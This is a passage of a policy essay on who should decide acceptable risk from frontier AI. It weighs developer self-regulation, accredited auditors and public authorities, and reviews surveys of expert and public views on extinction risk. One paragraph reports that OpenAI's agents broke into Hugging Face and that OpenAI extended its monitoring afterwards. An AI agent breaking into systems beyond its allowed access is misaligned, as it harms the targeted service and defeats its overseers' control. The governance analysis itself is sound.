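*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the best argument for leaving these decisions with developers for now. Karnofsky published it shortly before he began working on Anthropic's safety policy.

Karnofsky points out that nuclear regulators study a limited set of failures that could damage a reactor core, and drug regulators measure effects they have chosen beforehand. AI might eventually do anything a human mind can do, so its dangers are broader and vaguer. For example, there may be no well-grounded estimate of the risk from biological weapons until models that pose the danger already exist. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, and Karnofsky doesn't think it's realistic either to halt AI until then or to let it continue without precautions.

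He therefore wants companies to develop their safety policies the way they develop products, by publishing a rough version, using it and fixing what goes wrong. He shares the worry that rules made too early could do harm. He suggests that critics should worry less about the lack of rigour and more about how often a company revises its policy and whether it eventually resolves the open questions it has listed.

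Companies have revised their policies since then. OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which is the kind of learning Karnofsky had in mind, though another company suffered the break-in. Anthropic's largest revision, which dropped its promise to pause, is harder to assess. Karnofsky defends it, but a company that writes its own requirements can resolve an open question by removing the requirement. An outside judge would make that harder. Karnofsky would recommend regulation resembling drug approval, so he seems to see developer control as temporary.

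### Nobody can certify that the risk is low

Iteration works only while people can recover from their mistakes. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer doubt that recovery will remain possible. They wrote for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of disaster from AI, but the views are their own.

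Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible plan would avoid the mines people can detect, improve the detectors, and allow for mines that nobody can detect yet. They examined five companies' frameworks, all from March 2025 or earlier. Most made some attempt to avoid known dangers, but they largely ignored unknown ones, and none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable. The frameworks also relied heavily on tests, which can miss some of a model's capabilities.

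Collman and colleagues think that judging total risk properly would require estimating the chance that the developer had failed to foresee, detect, or protect against a dangerous ability. All three judges in the example took the figure of 1 in 2,000 as given, but if Collman and colleagues are right, nobody could supply such a figure with much confidence.

They don't discuss whether an independent judge would help, but their argument implies that one wouldn't supply the missing knowledge, because an outsider using the same tests would miss the same things. An outsider might be more candid, though. Collman and colleagues believe that commercial pressure discourages companies from making honest estimates, and they want numbers published even if they are guesses.

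Suppose an honest judge reported that the yearly risk lay somewhere between 1 in 50 and 1 in 50,000. A limit of 1 in 5,000 would be almost useless, because the outcome would depend on who bore the burden of proof. The judge would refuse every such model if the developer had to prove the risk was below the limit, and pass every one if the judge had to prove it was above. The decision would then be whether anyone should build these systems at all, which is too large a question to leave to a technical assessor. Collman and colleagues would probably welcome the refusals, since they think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone creates superintelligence now.

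Their argument is strongest for systems well beyond today's. METR could reasonably conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating dangerous research, because people had used it for months without signs of that. Karnofsky agrees with Collman and colleagues that the science is immature. They disagree about how long mistakes will remain small enough to learn from, and an independent judge wouldn't know that either.

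### Accredited auditors should decide

Accredited auditors could be more technically skilled than most governments and more independent than a developer's own staff. By comparing several developers' methods, they could notice if one company's monitoring was unusually weak. They could read confidential material without publishing it. Several firms could work at once, which would help them keep up with frequent releases, and each would risk losing its licence for poor work. The licensed verifiers that Fathom supports are similar, but they would judge frameworks rather than individual models.

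The review of Google DeepMind's safety case is encouraging because a small part-time team found serious gaps. A similar team with a licence and access to private evidence could presumably do better.

But technical skill was not enough for the same review, because the reviewers also had to choose their own definition of severe harm. That was reasonable for a published critique, but if their verdict had been binding, a definition chosen by six specialists would have set the limit for everyone.

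An accredited auditor's decision would be easier to defend if the auditor applied a limit that somebody else had set. Accreditation should also specify which question auditors have to answer. The auditor in the opening example was competent and independent, but approved the release regardless of the risk because nobody had asked about the risk.

### Public authorities should set the limit

Most of the people who might die in the attack haven't bought the model, own no shares in the developer, and never agreed to the risk. For this reason, five researchers writing for Tech Policy Press in 2025 argued that companies must not decide alone what is "safe enough". They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and check whether companies observe them. They note that food and drug manufacturers don't have the final say on the safety of their own products.

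*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that appetite for risk varies widely between institutions, sectors and countries. A limit set by one company therefore reflects that company's appetite. A public authority could set one limit for all developers in its territory, divide the total risk among them, and answer to voters if it chose badly.

Competition between countries might make governments reluctant to be strict, but it didn't stop people from asking what risk the public should bear from nuclear power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that the engineer Chauncey Starr developed early methods for judging those risks during an arms race with the Soviet Union. The comparison is imperfect because governments may regard the most capable AI models as strategic assets, whereas a power station wasn't itself a weapon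 in the arms race.

A public limit wouldn't make the risk easier to measure, but public authorities could decide who bears the burden of proof and how large a safety margin to require, and leave auditors to apply those rules. Public authorities have the strongest case for deciding questions of value, and that case would hold even if developers and auditors always understood the models better than they did.

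### What surveys have asked

If a public authority is to set the limit, it would help to know what risk the public would tolerate. Researchers do not seem to have put this question directly to either experts or the public in a good survey. In the best-known surveys, respondents estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but someone who thinks the chance of human extinction is 5% may believe that even one in a million would be too high.

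*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a similar question before the event, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

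In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The poll doesn't establish the title's claim that these voters don't care, because a voter can find a risk intolerable and still rank the cost of living above it.

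Surveys about who should be in charge are a little more relevant. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people who should "manage risks from advanced AI". The options were companies, national governments, and international or non-governmental bodies, and none of them describes a government setting the limit and auditors applying it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts assign responsibility for reducing risks, but a company could be responsible for reducing a risk without having the right to decide how much of it is acceptable.

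According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 51–78% of AI experts in a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues agreed that third parties should set the thresholds, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model breached one. The article in Tech Policy Press, which seems to describe the same survey, reports only that experts commented that thresholds might not work unless legitimate third parties identified them. "Third parties" could mean a regulator, an auditor or a panel of academics, so even 78% agreement wouldn't settle which of them should decide.
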